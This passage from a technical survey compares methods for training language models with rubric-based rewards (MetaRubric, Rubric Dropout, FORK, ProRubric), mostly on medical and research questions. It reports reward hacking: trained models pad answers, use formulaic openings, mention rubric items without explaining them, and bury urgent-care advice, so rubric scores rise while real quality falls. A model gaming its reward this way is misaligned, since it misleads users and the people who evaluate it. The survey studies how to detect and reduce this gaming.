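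MetaRubric outperformed standard GRPO training with a fixed rubric by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, but outperformed the best of three other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller lead could be due to chance.

Training on the finished rubric alone helped much less than training with the rubric as it was revised. On HealthBench-Hard, a more difficult subset of HealthBench, MetaRubric raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to 13.0%. Retraining the model from the beginning with the final rubric gave only 9.0%. A criterion that corrects the mistakes of a partly trained model may be of little help to an untrained one.

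Because each revision must preserve the original requirement, MetaRubric can clarify criteria but can't add missing ones. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model for research tasks, does add criteria during training. According to Ryu and colleagues, its rubric draws on search results and grows to cover useful content the model has newly found and bad behaviour in its answers. Adding criteria isn't a reliable fix, though. Ryu and colleagues tested OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria by comparing the student's answers with the untrained model's. The student was preferred to the untrained model on only 10.6% of prompts, up from 3.1%.

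Rubric Dropout randomly removes about 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, without changing the wording of the rest. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A formulaic opening that satisfies "is well organised" adds nothing to the score when that criterion is absent. Removing similarly worded criteria together works better, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric can still reward the same trick.

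Hiding criteria at random mostly slows the decline. With all criteria, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on ResearchQA peaked at 67.5% and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria hidden, it peaked at 69.8% and had fallen 16.4 points by the same step. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than hiding criteria, but finding the peak requires a better judge than the one used in training. Hiding criteria also can't make up for a criterion the rubric lacks, because it will be missing from every random selection too.

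### Penalising unnecessary or false content

Ryu and colleagues' method, FORK, addresses the imbalance between including and avoiding. A model splits each answer into sentences and checks whether each one is factually correct and helps to meet a criterion. If several sentences address the same criterion, they share the credit for it, so repetition earns little. The reward combines two shares:

reward = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

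P is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary, and R is the usual rubric score. In the kettle example, suppose all four sentences of the original reply are correct and necessary, but only six of the twelve in the longer reply are. The original reply's reward is 2 × 1 × 0.56 / 1.56, or 0.71. The longer reply's reward is now lower, at 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67.

In medicine, training with the usual reward produced answers averaging 9,195 characters, compared with 3,533 for FORK and 2,432 before training. FORK's answers met 32.5% of the criteria by weight, slightly less than the 35.7% for the usual reward but far more than the untrained model's 22.6%. Adding two criteria to the rubric, one for necessity and one for correctness, achieved almost nothing, and the trained model was preferred on only 4.3% of prompts. Two more criteria probably carry too little weight among the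 30 or so in a typical RubricHub medical rubric.

FORK's win rate of 68.0% is only 2.6 points higher than the 65.4% that Ryu and colleagues got by rewarding the model directly when a judge preferred its answer overall to the untrained model's. FORK's main advantage over that approach is that its answers met more of the criteria.

With an induced rubric, FORK also risks penalising content that experts value. It treats a sentence as unnecessary if it doesn't help to meet any criterion, so it penalises content that only a missing criterion would reward. The usual reward only fails to reward such content. FORK is therefore safest with a rubric whose coverage is already good.

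### Changing how criteria combine

When the score is an ordinary weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the decline in medicine to this. After training on summed criteria, a 4-billion-parameter model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

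The paper's method, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five stages of the task, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with this reward gave an answer to the same question that was about half as long and met both of the physicians' criteria.

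Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics omit, so they also tested grouping the original criteria without changing their wording. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge give the whole list one rating, which also worked well for Gunjal and colleagues, raised it to 36.7. Neither change filled a gap in the rubric, so summing the criteria must be part of the problem. Answer length alone doesn't explain the decline, because the score was still only 27.1 when answers were made 42% shorter.

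But all of these scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1, and missing criteria could account for much of the remaining drop. Training the model to imitate the example answers supplied with the same data gave 66.3, so the prompts and answers were suitable for training.

The paper also includes a test that a developer could run on any induced rubric before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. With summed criteria, naming a rubric item without explaining it added 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9. With ProRubric, the first edit added 2.2 points and the second lowered the reward by 2.2. A rubric that adds more for a mention than it deducts for omitting the main recommendation is likely to cause trouble in training.

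### What training results say about a rubric

The result of a training run depends on the judge, the algorithm and the length of training as well as the rubric. In Fan and Yoon's experiments, one model answered 51.6% of the medical research questions correctly after training with GRPO and 70.8% after training with a variant of it. Yang, Guo and colleagues' results on ResearchQA depended heavily on when they stopped training. So the criteria may have little to do with a poor result, and a run may produce a good result only because it ended before the model began exploiting a weakness.

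A rubric score that rises while overall quality falls is more informative, because a developer can then look for the cause. If the gain disappears when a stronger judge applies the same rubric to the same answers, the training judge scored the answers wrongly. If the gain remains, the rubric is missing something or its criteria combine badly. Retraining with the same criteria grouped differently can help show which.

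A gain on a benchmark whose rubric resembles the training rubric is weak evidence that answers have improved. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria independently of RubricHub, but about 76% of the criteria's weight is also for including something in the answer. A model that learns to include more will tend to score higher on both. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, training raised the HealthBench score from 0.21 to 0.31, while the panel's overall rating of the same model's answers fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A similar decline could have accompanied the HealthBench gains reported for ROPD and Rubricon.

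Known answers are a more independent standard, but only some questions have them. Each of Fan and Yoon's training rubrics also contained the correct answer to its question, so the improvement is weak evidence about the other criteria. For open-ended work, the best test is for experts to compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric or knowing which is which. In these studies, language models made all the overall comparisons. If experts preferred the untrained model as often as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did, a test with 30 pairs would detect this large decline about nine times out of ten.
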